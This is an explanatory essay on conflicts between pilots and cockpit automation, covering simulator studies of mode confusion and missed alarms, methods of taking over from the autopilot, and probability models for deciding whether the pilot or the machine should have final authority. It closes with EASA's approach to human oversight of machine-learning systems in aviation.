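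Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when the researchers asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Only four pilots included this step without prompting, and one of those didn't know why it mattered.

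Some pilots argued afterwards that they could just hold the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't expect the levers to move would do so. Even a pilot who expects the movement may fail to hold them back, as in the Tahiti accident, where one lever slipped free.

The pilots also had to explain how to leave approach mode once the autopilot had locked on to the radio beams leading to the runway. There were three ways: pressing the go-around buttons, retuning a radio, or switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, which display steering cues. Three pilots knew all of them and seven knew none. Six thought pressing the approach button again would work. A pilot who had to turn immediately to avoid another aircraft could waste several seconds pressing buttons that did nothing.

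Later the researchers made the signal that guides the descent fail. Its symbols disappeared from the main attitude display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the display, so a disappearing symbol is evidently a poor warning.

The experiment measured what pilots could explain more than what they would do, so it may overstate the danger in some situations. It's still good evidence that pilots can have gaps in their knowledge without realizing it. Most of these pilots had flown the aircraft for years without needing the missing knowledge, and one told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this."

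### Finding conflicts before anyone flies

Pizziol and colleagues looked for potential surprises in the logic of an autopilot before testing it on pilots. They used a type of diagram called a Petri net. In their model, each place in the diagram stands for a state, such as "level" or "climb", and a token marks the current state. A transition, or change of state, can happen only when every place that feeds it contains a token, and it then moves the tokens on.

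One token marks the autopilot's mode, and another marks the mode the pilot thinks it is in. When the pilot selects a climb, both tokens move from "level" to "climb". When the autopilot changes mode by itself and the pilot misses the change, only the autopilot's token moves.

The simulator autopilot from the first section, which climbs by itself near its maximum speed, provides a simple example.

| Event | Autopilot's token | Pilot's token | Can the shared change from "level" to "climb" happen? |
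|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects level flight | Level | Level | Yes |
| Speed comes within 5 knots of the maximum | Climb | Level | No |

The shared transition needs a token in each "level" place, but the autopilot's token is gone, so the transition is "dead", meaning it can no longer happen. An analyst can search the net for dead transitions without listing every possible misunderstanding.

The search found three ways the automation could surprise the crew. One was the unwanted climb. The autopilot could also disconnect after a brief overspeed, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the sound that normally announces a disconnection. Finally, it could level off during a descent because the speed protection commanded a climb while the pilot had selected a lower altitude.

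The method assumes that pilots know what they have selected and understand every mode change they notice. The 737 pilots often didn't, so it will miss some conflicts, and Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee a complete list.

### Ten pilots who expected trouble

The team then put ten general aviation pilots through all three conflicts in a motion simulator. Their experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 hours. They knew they would face abnormal situations and had practised recovering from each one during an hour of training.

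| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Solved | Time to first useful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed towards traffic instead of staying level | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9 seconds (one pilot) |
| Disconnected just before levelling off | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 to 37 seconds |
| Levelled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 | 25 to 40 seconds (three pilots) |

The unwanted climb happened soon after take-off, while the pilots were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. All eight pilots who failed to stop it said afterwards that they had not noticed the mode change or the height error, though one had reacted at the time as if something was wrong.

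Every pilot noticed the disconnection, probably because they were already watching the altimeter as the aircraft neared its target height. They could fix it by pressing the autopilot button again, but the median time to a first useful action was 14 seconds. In the interrupted descent, only one pilot said he understood what had happened, and the others thought the autopilot had failed.

These results are striking because the pilots had just practised the same situations. But the sample was small, every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, and light-aircraft pilots flying alone may do worse than an airline crew. The experiment also showed a limit of the model, which treats the three conflicts alike although pilots handled the disconnection far better than the other two. The model can help designers find possible conflicts, but they still need to test pilots in a simulator to find out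 how dangerous each one is.

Pizziol and colleagues suggest changing the mode logic where possible. Otherwise, the display could show why the aircraft is behaving as it is, for instance that it has levelled off because the speed is too high.

### Alarms that pilots don't notice

A louder or brighter alarm may not help a pilot who is already absorbed in the conflict. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) studied this in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, using a ground robot that participants steered by video while trying to read the words on a target. At the crucial moment, the experimenters triggered a low-battery fault, which made the robot take over and start driving back to base.

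The participants had learned that they should let it go. The screen showed an orange battery symbol and message, a flashing mode change and the words "Back to base". But eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the target, and later said they had noticed none of the changes.

For another 11 people, the system blanked the video for one second, showed an explanation in its place for three seconds, and then restored the video with the explanation on top. All 11 noticed the fault, and ten let the robot return. The eleventh chose to continue because they judged that the battery would last.

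This would be hard to copy directly in a cockpit. The robot stood still while the message appeared, but an aircraft keeps moving, and blanking a pilot's main display near the ground could be dangerous. The experiment also doesn't show whether the blanking was necessary or whether an explanation in the right place would have been enough.

Pilots can also miss alarms. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 28 general aviation pilots each made two simulated landings. All of them heard an alarm when it sounded on its own, but 11 failed to report it or react properly when it sounded during a dangerous windshear. Only three of those 11 had already heard it in the landing without windshear. If half the pilots flew in each order, 3 of 14 pilots with that earlier exposure missed the alarm, compared with 8 of 14 without it. This suggests that hearing an alarm in training helps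 pilots notice it later, at least within the same session.

### How much does startle slow a pilot down?

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) distinguish startle, a stress reaction to something sudden and threatening, from surprise, which occurs when something doesn't match what a person expected. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a motion simulator. As they flew, they listened to a series of digits and clicked a button once for each odd digit and twice for each even one.

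Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with a response about 0.05 seconds slower, so the most startled pilots would respond only about 0.2 seconds later than the least startled. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between scenarios and pilots.

The pilots only had to click a button, which is much simpler than diagnosing a fault, and they knew they were safe, so a real emergency would probably slow them more. Still, a startle delay of this size can't explain why the 737 MAX crews took so much longer to respond to MCAS than the three seconds Boeing had assumed. They probably spent most of the extra time working out what was wrong.

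In one scenario, which resembled the MAX accidents, a bird damaged the angle-of-attack sensor at 800 feet, setting off a continuous false stall warning and a stick shaker. Pilots responded more slowly for much of the 28 seconds measured, possibly because the noise continued, whereas the effect of a lightning strike faded quickly. This result modestly supports the Canadian regulator's demand for a way to silence a false warning on the MAX.

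Giving pilots more to do may also keep them ready to react. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) reports that pilots in cruise reacted significantly faster with the autothrust off, without a significant increase in mental workload. This result might not hold during a busy approach.

### The 2013 working group and pilot training

The US working group PARC/CAST found that mode confusion had continued despite better displays and training. Investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27 percent of the accidents the group reviewed. In more than half, the pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning they weren't involved enough in flying the aircraft to take over when necessary. In about a quarter, they had too much confidence in the automation. Sarter and Woods were members of the group, so its findings aren't wholly independent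 of their earlier work.

The group also examined notes by observers on normal airline flights. Many airlines had told pilots to call out and cross-check every mode change, but pilots who did so still became confused. Those who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what a selection would make the aircraft do. Several airlines admitted that they had emphasized announcing modes too much and watching the flight path too little.

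Accident reports, however, make pilots look worse than they are. Equipment malfunctions occurred on 20 percent of the normal flights in the data, and crews usually dealt with them successfully.

The group recommended more hand flying, strategies for failures that have no checklist, and future autopilots with fewer and simpler modes. Woods had been asking for part of this since the 1990s. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) quotes him complaining to a pilots' union forum that the industry still hadn't taken seriously the need to practise unusual situations and rapid chains of failures. An audience member pointed out that airlines expected pilots to rescue an aircraft by hand but required them to use the automation for almost the whole flight.

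Training has since moved in the direction the group wanted. Chen and colleagues report that American and European regulators have added startle and surprise to their requirements for upset training. The FAA has also urged pilots in alerts and circulars to keep up their manual skills and check whether the automation's outputs are reasonable, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

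The experiments only partly support relying on training. Exposure to an alarm seemed to help pilots hear it, and more experienced pilots slowed down less in Chen and colleagues' simulator. But most of the Toulouse pilots missed the unwanted climb even after an hour of practice. Training probably works better for problems that pilots notice than for mode changes they miss.

### Four ways to take over

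A takeover succeeds only if the crew can complete every step before the aircraft hits something or becomes impossible to recover:

t_notice + t_diagnose + t_act + t_recover < t_available

The Nagoya crew had only 5 to 10 seconds to discover the problem, because they needed the rest of the available time to trim the stabilizer back. The Toulouse pilots took a median of 14 seconds to discover a much simpler problem.

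The methods of taking over differ most in how much diagnosis they require. The times for force, buttons and cutout switches in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | Time to act | What the pilot must know | What the crew loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force on the controls | About a second | Very little, if the system yields to force | The autopilot, if force disconnects it; a soft limit, only while the pilot keeps pushing or pulling |
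| Disconnect button | About a second | That the autopilot is the cause, and that the aircraft may be out of trim | Automatic steering, but not envelope protection |
| Cutout switches on the 737 MAX | A second or two, after restoring the trim | That the stabilizer is moving wrongly, and that trimming should come first | All electric trim, including the thumb switches |
| Switching off air data units on an Airbus | 28 seconds with a procedure on one Qantas flight; 55 minutes without one on Lufthansa 1829 | Which units are supplying false data | Usually little with one unit off; alpha protection with two off |

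Using force on the controls is the way to regain control that requires the least knowledge, because a startled pilot will pull or push anyway. *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, describes a NASA cockpit concept that makes full use of this. As the aircraft nears a stall, the stick pushes back, but the pilot can overpower it and use the aircraft's full capability. If the pilot lets go, the automation steadies the aircraft. The stick's position always matches the command reaching the control surfaces, so a pilot holding it can feel what the automation is doing. That should make otherwise hidden changes much easier to notice.

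Pilots can override the automation by force even when they are wrong, as the Colgan captain did when he overpowered the stick pusher. But force fails where the designers have made exceptions, as Airbus had for go-around mode on the A300.

A disconnect button is nearly as quick, but it stops only the autopilot. On Lufthansa 1829, pressing it removed a safety margin and let alpha protection start the dive. Pilots must also take over flying immediately. Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot quoted by Rosenkrans, wanted pilots to practise by hand what the autopilot normally does, so that they would already know the right pitch attitudes when it disconnected.

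The MAX's cutout switches are simple to operate, but the crew must restore the trim first, as the Ethiopian accident showed.

Switching off data units requires the most knowledge, since turning off a good unit can leave the automation acting on false readings. The Boeing 777's single switch for disconnecting its primary flight computers avoids that problem, because the crew only has to recognise that the computers are responding wrongly. But disconnecting the computers also removes their envelope protection. If the pilots have mistaken a real stall for a false one, they will have switched off the function meant to prevent it.

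## Who should have the final say

Designers have to choose years in advance between hard limits and limits that pilots can override, without knowing which conflicts will occur. Some people would always give the pilot final authority, some would give it to the machine within fixed limits, and others think who has it should depend on the situation.

### The argument for the pilot

The traditional argument for human authority starts from responsibility. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) explain in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that people usually hold humans responsible for a system's safety and therefore treat them as in command of it. They cite the cockpit automation researchers Charles Billings and David Woods for this view. Billings's approach, human-centred automation, gives the human final authority. A machine violates that principle if it takes control on its own judgement,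 even briefly.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out the pilots' position on November 12, 2025, in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy*, which covers any system that can move the control surfaces or change the thrust. IFALPA calls for pilots to be able to take full control whenever they want, without "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". If a system changes its own status, the pilots should see this clearly and be able to reverse it at once. They should also be able to disengage a malfunctioning system completely, by a simple and intuitive method.

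Several of the accidents support these demands. The Ethiopian first officer was not strong enough to turn the 737 MAX's trim wheel, and the Lufthansa crew needed 55 minutes to find the right switch. IFALPA doesn't mention hard limits, but a pilot who can't exceed one doesn't have full control as IFALPA uses the term.

This position is weak because pilots have to recognise a malfunction before they can sensibly disengage anything. The Colgan captain pulled against a stick pusher that was working correctly. IFALPA wants pilots to know the systems well enough to understand the state of the automation at all times, but it also wants training that isn't burdensome and doesn't add complex procedures. Achieving both would be hard, given how much the experienced 737 pilots in Sarter and Woods's study didn't know.

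Pilots also need practice to use their authority well. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO (2022), advises that the pilot flying should keep the authority to choose the level of automation. But the European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* warns that relying too much on automation can erode pilots' flying skills and decision-making. A pilot who has lost those skills may fly badly even after taking over correctly.

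### The argument for fixed limits

Designers who favour hard limits can argue that a few commands are almost never right, and that engineers with months of flight-test data can identify them better than a frightened pilot can in two seconds. For example, a wing loses lift beyond its critical angle of attack, whoever is flying. This argument doesn't require a computer to have better judgement than a pilot. The pilots still decide everything else, including where to go and how low to fly.

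This is a strong argument about the true angle of attack, but the computers have to enforce the limit using a measured or predicted angle. The measurement was false on Qantas 72, and the prediction was misleading at Bilbao. Even if the designers are right about the aerodynamics, the computers can be wrong in a particular conflict with the pilots.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Airbus and Boeing philosophies and concludes that they carry different risks and neither is necessarily perfect. It recommends that manufacturers apply a philosophy consistently and explain any departure from it to existing users, neither of which Boeing did with MCAS.

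### Inagaki and Sheridan's model

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. Their probability model concerns driving, but it also fits many cockpit conflicts.

The analysis starts with a driver who fails to do something necessary, such as braking when the car in front slows sharply. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. U means the situation is unsafe, and S means it is safe. A means the driver is acting, and NA means the driver is not. Quotation marks indicate the computer's assessment, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it detects a real danger, and P("U"|S) is the probability of a false alarm.

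The computer works in this order:

1. It judges whether the traffic situation is safe. If it concludes "S", it does nothing.
2. If it concludes "U", it checks whether the driver is braking.
3. If it concludes "NA", it gives a warning or brakes automatically.

If errors in the first two steps are independent, the chance that automatic braking prevents the accident is:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning works only if the driver responds, so its chance of success is:

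P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver brakes | warning)

If the computer is right 99 percent of the time at each step and 80 percent of drivers respond to the warning, automatic braking prevents 98 percent of the accidents and the warning prevents 78 percent.

Both designs also make the same number of false interventions. When the road is safe and the driver is not braking, the chance of one is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). But a false warning is only annoying, while sudden braking on a clear road could cause a rear-end collision.

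The second situation is closer to alpha protection. A driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind. The computer detects that the driver is about to change lanes, then checks whether the change is safe. It can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection) or ignore the steering input for a while (hard protection). The table uses the same 99 percent figure for each of the computer's judgements, with the assumption that 80 percent of drivers give way to a warning and 90 percent to a stiffer wheel.

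| Design | Calculation | Accidents prevented | If the lane change was actually safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8 | 78% | The driver is annoyed but can continue |
| Soft protection | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9 | 88% | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 0.99 × 0.99 | 98% | The driver can't change lanes |

Hard protection always comes out best at preventing accidents in this model, because the figure for each other design is hard protection's figure multiplied by a probability of at most 1. This makes the result less informative than it looks. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the harm from false interventions but don't assign it a value, and the choice between hard and soft protection depends on that value.

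The assumption that pilots and computers err independently also doesn't always hold in aircraft. At Bilbao, the second pilot correctly pulled back on the stick, but this made the computers more likely to predict a stall.

Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier tested these designs in a driving simulator, with a computer that never made mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they didn't fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. This may help explain why the union pilots who tested the A330 and 777 preferred soft limits, even though soft limits did not produce better flight results.

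### A rule for deciding a conflict

Adding costs to the probabilities gives a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the machine is right, given that it and the pilot disagree. L_P is the cost of wrongly obeying the pilot, and L_M is the cost of wrongly obeying the machine. The machine should prevail when:

p × L_P > (1 − p) × L_M

Equivalently, p must be greater than L_M/(L_P + L_M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the machine should have the final say whenever it is more likely than not to be right. The numbers in this table are invented.

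| Situation | p | L_P | L_M | p × L_P | (1 − p) × L_M | Who should prevail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors agree | 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 | Machine |
| Sensors disagree | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 | Pilot |
| Pilot wants more than 2.5 g to avoid a mountain | 0.8 | 20 | 100 | 16 | 20 | Pilot |

In the first row, the pilot should prevail only if wrongly obeying the machine would be more than 19 times as harmful as wrongly obeying the pilot. The third row quantifies Rogers's argument about load limits. A pull of 2.5 g is probably enough, but an unnecessary harder pull might only bend the aircraft, while wrongly blocking one would fly it into the mountain.

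A moderately informative warning sign is enough to lower the probability that the machine is right from 0.95 to 0.3. Suppose the machine is right in 1,900 of 2,000 conflicts. The sensors disagree in 19 of those 1,900 conflicts (1 percent) and in 45 of the 100 where the machine is wrong. When the sensors disagree, the machine is therefore right in only 19 of 64 conflicts, or about 30 percent.

The rule assumes that one side is right and the other wrong. At Nagoya, either command would probably have been safe on its own. In a conflict like that, how quickly one side prevails matters much more than which side it is.

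#### Why p has to come from conflicts

To decide whether the automation or the pilots should have the final say, a designer needs to know how often each is right when they disagree. A protection's success rate across all flights, even 99.999 percent, doesn't show this. Suppose that in a million flights, pilots pull towards a real stall on 40 and the protection correctly stops them. On another 10, false data trigger the protection and the pilots rightly resist. The protection is right on 999,990 flights and the pilots on 999,960. In the 50 conflicts, the protection is right 40 times, so p, the probability that it is right in a conflict, is 0.8.

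If better training reduced the 40 pilot errors to 5, the protection would be as reliable as before, but p would fall to 5/15, or 0.33. The pilot should then prevail if the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. A hard limit that made sense for one group of pilots could therefore be wrong for a better-trained group, even with the same software.

Alarm designers face the same problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* points out that when real hazards are rare, a system that misses few of them will produce a high proportion of false alarms. People may then start to ignore it.

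Without a public count of how often alpha protection activates, outsiders can't calculate its p.

#### Comparing the human and the machine over a whole task

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, developed a related method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure before anyone checks. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of relying on either one is:

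f × m × C_miss + (1 − f) × a × C_false

Here f is the probability of a failure, m is the miss rate, a is the false alarm rate, and the two C terms measure how bad each mistake is.

Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 cases. The pilot misses 20 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of normal cases, while the machine makes each kind of error 1 percent of the time. If a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the expected harm over 1,000 cases is about 21 units for the pilot and 11 for the machine. If a false alarm does 10 units of harm, perhaps because it makes the aircraft dive, the totals become about 30 and 101. The machine is then the worse choice, even though it is still much better at detecting failures.

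This method is consistent with the conflict rule. When the pilot and the machine reach the same decision, the outcome is the same whoever is in charge, so only the conflicts affect the comparison. The method's advantage is that designers can measure misses and false alarms in simulators, separately for pilots and machines, without waiting for real conflicts.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. For example, a regulator might reject the design with the lower average loss if its worst failure would kill everyone on board.

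### Situations that nobody foresaw

Pilots' groups argue that designers can't anticipate every emergency. IFALPA says an automated system may not be adequate in unforeseen circumstances, so pilots should be able to select a lower level of automation. Dalcher's *Why the Pilot Cannot be Blamed* describes the crash of a supersonic fighter whose protection system prevented the pilot from regaining control. The F-16 stuck in a deep stall was a similar case.

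These cases show that p can be much lower in an unforeseen situation than in the ones the designers tested. But such a situation is usually new to the pilot too, and the pilot may have confusing instruments and very little time. The Lion Air pilots were right to pull back, but the China Airlines 747 crew were disoriented and did not believe instruments that were working.

The conflict rule also suggests that unforeseen situations would have to be quite common to justify abandoning limits. Suppose the machine is right in 95 percent of ordinary conflicts but only 20 percent of unforeseen ones. If 5 percent of conflicts are unforeseen, the machine is still right in about 91 percent of all conflicts (p = 0.91). If both kinds of error are equally harmful, unforeseen situations would have to make up 60 percent of conflicts before the pilot should always prevail.

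The objection is a much better argument for letting pilots override the limits than for removing them. The engineers kept the F-16's limits and added a switch for the situation they had missed. Such a switch does little harm if pilots use it rarely and correctly, but a pilot who doesn't understand the situation may use it at the wrong time.

### When there is no time for a human decision

Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a person can fail to respond properly because they don't notice the danger, misunderstand it or don't foresee what will happen next. Even someone who understands the situation perfectly can run out of time. If an aircraft will hit the ground in five seconds and the pilot needs ten to respond, giving the pilot final authority is pointless.

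A shortage of time is a strong argument for letting a machine act when its data are reliable. When they aren't, having less time makes things worse, because the pilot can't correct the machine's mistake either, as on Qantas 72. Under the conflict rule, less time increases the harm from wrongly obeying the machine as well as the harm from waiting for the pilot.

Many current systems hand control to the pilot when the situation becomes too difficult for the automation. Lisanne Bainbridge criticised this division of work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator, who still has to deal with the abnormal conditions. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) points out that an autopilot that disconnects when it becomes ineffective may hand control back to the pilot at the worst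 possible time.

Their solution is to show the pilot how much control the autopilot has left. They call this the capacity for manoeuvre, and for a single control surface it is:

c = 1 − |u|/u_max

Here u is how far the autopilot is moving the surface and u_max is the farthest it can move it. An autopilot using 12 of the 15 available degrees has a capacity of 0.2. On China Airlines Flight 006, such a display might have shown the crew that the autopilot was running out of roll control, if they had looked at it.

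In one version of shared control, the pilot takes over from the autopilot when the remaining control capacity gets too low. In another, the pilot supervises and gives the autopilot an estimate of how badly the controls are damaged so it can adjust. In simulator tests, both versions helped the aircraft follow its intended path more closely and kept more control in reserve. But the participants were one airline pilot with 2,600 flying hours and several university students, all trained for the task. The results don't show that a surprised airline crew could estimate the damage well enough to help.

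### Responsibility without control

The argument from responsibility can also be used against hard limits. If the law holds pilots responsible for the whole flight, it seems unfair to let a machine override their commands. A pilot could then be blamed for a crash they had tried to prevent.

That is a good reason to change who is responsible, but a weaker reason to change who controls the aircraft. If a hard limit saves more people than it kills, removing it just to clarify the pilot's legal position would be a mistake. The manufacturer chose the limit and the regulator approved it, so they should be responsible when it wrongly overrides a pilot. Spanish investigators did roughly this after the Bilbao accident, which they attributed to the protection activating in conditions its designers hadn't considered.

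Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had only a moment to act, just because the operator was formally in charge. The Ethiopian crew had cutout switches, a written procedure and formal final authority, but the design gave them very little time to use these in the right order.

Car crashes provide more evidence that formal authority isn't enough. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to play a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. The drivers were responsible and could take over at any time, but the manufacturer could have predicted that some wouldn't.

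### Designs between the extremes

Whether a soft limit is better than a hard one depends on which pilots push through it. Suppose a fraction g of mistaken pilots give way when the controls get heavier, and a fraction r of correct pilots push through. By the same reasoning as the conflict rule, a soft limit is better than a hard one when:

(1 − p) × r × L_M > p × (1 − g) × L_P

The left side is the harm pilots avoid by overriding the automation when they are correct, and the right side is the harm they cause by overriding it when they are mistaken.

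Suppose the automation is right in 95 percent of the cases where it overrides a pilot, and both kinds of mistake would do equal harm. A soft limit, which pilots can push through, is then better only if fewer than about 1 in 19 mistaken pilots do so, even if every correct pilot does. Expecting so few seems optimistic for a stick pusher, since the Colgan instructor estimated that three-quarters of pilots in the simulator tried to resist it. If the automation is right only 30 percent of the time, the soft limit is better as long as at least 43 percent of correct pilots push through, even if every mistaken pilot does too. Soft limits therefore make most sense for protections that are often wrong, or where a pilot's mistake would do little damage.

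Another option is a hard limit that lapses when the data are doubtful. In the earlier example of 2,000 conflicts, the machine would be wrong 100 times if it always prevailed, compared with 1,900 times for the pilots. The sensors disagreed in 64 of those conflicts. If the pilots prevailed in those 64 and the machine in the remaining 1,936, the pilots would be wrong 19 times and the machine 55 times, for a total of 74 mistakes.

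The A330 did something like this when it switched to alternate law after the second Qantas pitch-down, though too late to help the injured passengers. The redesigned MCAS does it much earlier, by not activating when its two sensors disagree. This approach works badly when several sensors fail in the same way, as on Lufthansa 1829, where the computers rejected the good sensor. Pilots also have to know that the protection has gone, which makes IFALPA's demand for clear, immediate notice of automatic changes especially important. A crew who still expect the computers to prevent a stall may let the aircraft get too slow.

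A machine can also wait until the last moment before acting, as the Air Force's ground collision system does. Inagaki and Sheridan explain that waiting lets the computer collect more information, which makes it less likely to mistakenly detect a danger. Waiting makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to react, but it hinders an automatic response much less. It also gives the pilot every chance to act first, which prevents many potential conflicts.

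But if the machine is still wrong at the last moment, the pilot may have no time to correct it. Waiting is therefore best for aircraft that can recover quickly and have good data about the danger.

Inagaki and Sheridan prefer to combine the two kinds of authority, so that the machine can take control without asking and the human can take it back. This is probably the best general approach when the pilot has several seconds to respond. But it needs a firm rule about what happens next, because otherwise the two may keep taking control from each other and repeat the conflict at Nagoya.

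### Machine learning and the final say

All the protections in these accidents followed rules that engineers had written. A machine-learning system instead develops its behaviour from data, and European regulators have started to work out how much authority it should have in aviation.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on the subject, published in March 2024, sorts these systems largely by authority:

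- **Level 1:** The system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries out the actions.
- **Level 2:** The system can choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees it, can overrule it at any time and remains accountable.
- **Level 3:** The system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or isn't involved.

A learned version of the A320's alpha protection would not fit EASA's Level 2, because the pilots can't overrule a hard limit. EASA wrote that accountability at Level 3 would need specific consideration, since authority would pass to the machine.

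The latest version is Proposed Issue 03, which EASA published on June 3, 2026. It explores Level 3 operations, in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026), and was open for comments until August 12. A blog post about it, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two substitutes for direct human supervision. A remote person could step in when the system raised an alert, or a separate automatic system could do the supervising. The second option would give the final say to another machine, so designers would also have to estimate how often that machine was right.

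Concept papers aren't binding, but EASA is also preparing formal rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the act requires that people be able to disregard, override and stop high-risk AI systems. The paper also cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which overreliance on the AI accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with its help. A legal power to override a system does little good if people don't notice when to use it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) likewise says that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

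#### Why p is harder to estimate

Engineers can work out which conditions trigger a rule they have written and estimate how often those conditions occur without real danger. They can also correct the rule after an accident, as Airbus did after Bilbao by removing one term from a formula. A learned system may have no comparable term to correct. Its developers can observe what it does in the cases they test but can't easily predict what it will do in others.

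EASA says written requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, which depends heavily on its data and can be sensitive to changes in the operating context. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, gives a similar reason why existing aviation software standards aren't sufficient. The standards are designed for developers who work from requirements, whereas machine-learning developers work largely from data.

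Testing every condition is rarely possible. EASA suggests dividing the range of operating conditions into small boxes and checking how well the data cover them, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten inputs with ten ranges each produce 10 billion boxes, and 20 inputs produce 10 billion times as many. Conflicts between pilots and automation are likely to occur in unusual conditions, where data are scarcest.

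Counting real conflicts would take a long time too. If a learned protection had been right in all of its first 100 conflicts, its true probability of being right in a conflict could still plausibly be as low as 0.97. If its developers then retrained it, those conflicts would no longer be reliable evidence about the new version.

Written rules don't remove this uncertainty, since Airbus's reviews and tests missed the flaw in the A330's filter. But once investigators knew what had happened on Qantas 72, they could explain exactly why the filter had failed.

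In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially accept machine learning only in components below the two highest levels of safety criticality. Those levels generally cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. An unwanted pitch-down like the one on Qantas 72 is classed as hazardous, so the limit would probably rule out a learned system that could move an airliner's elevator against the pilot's command.
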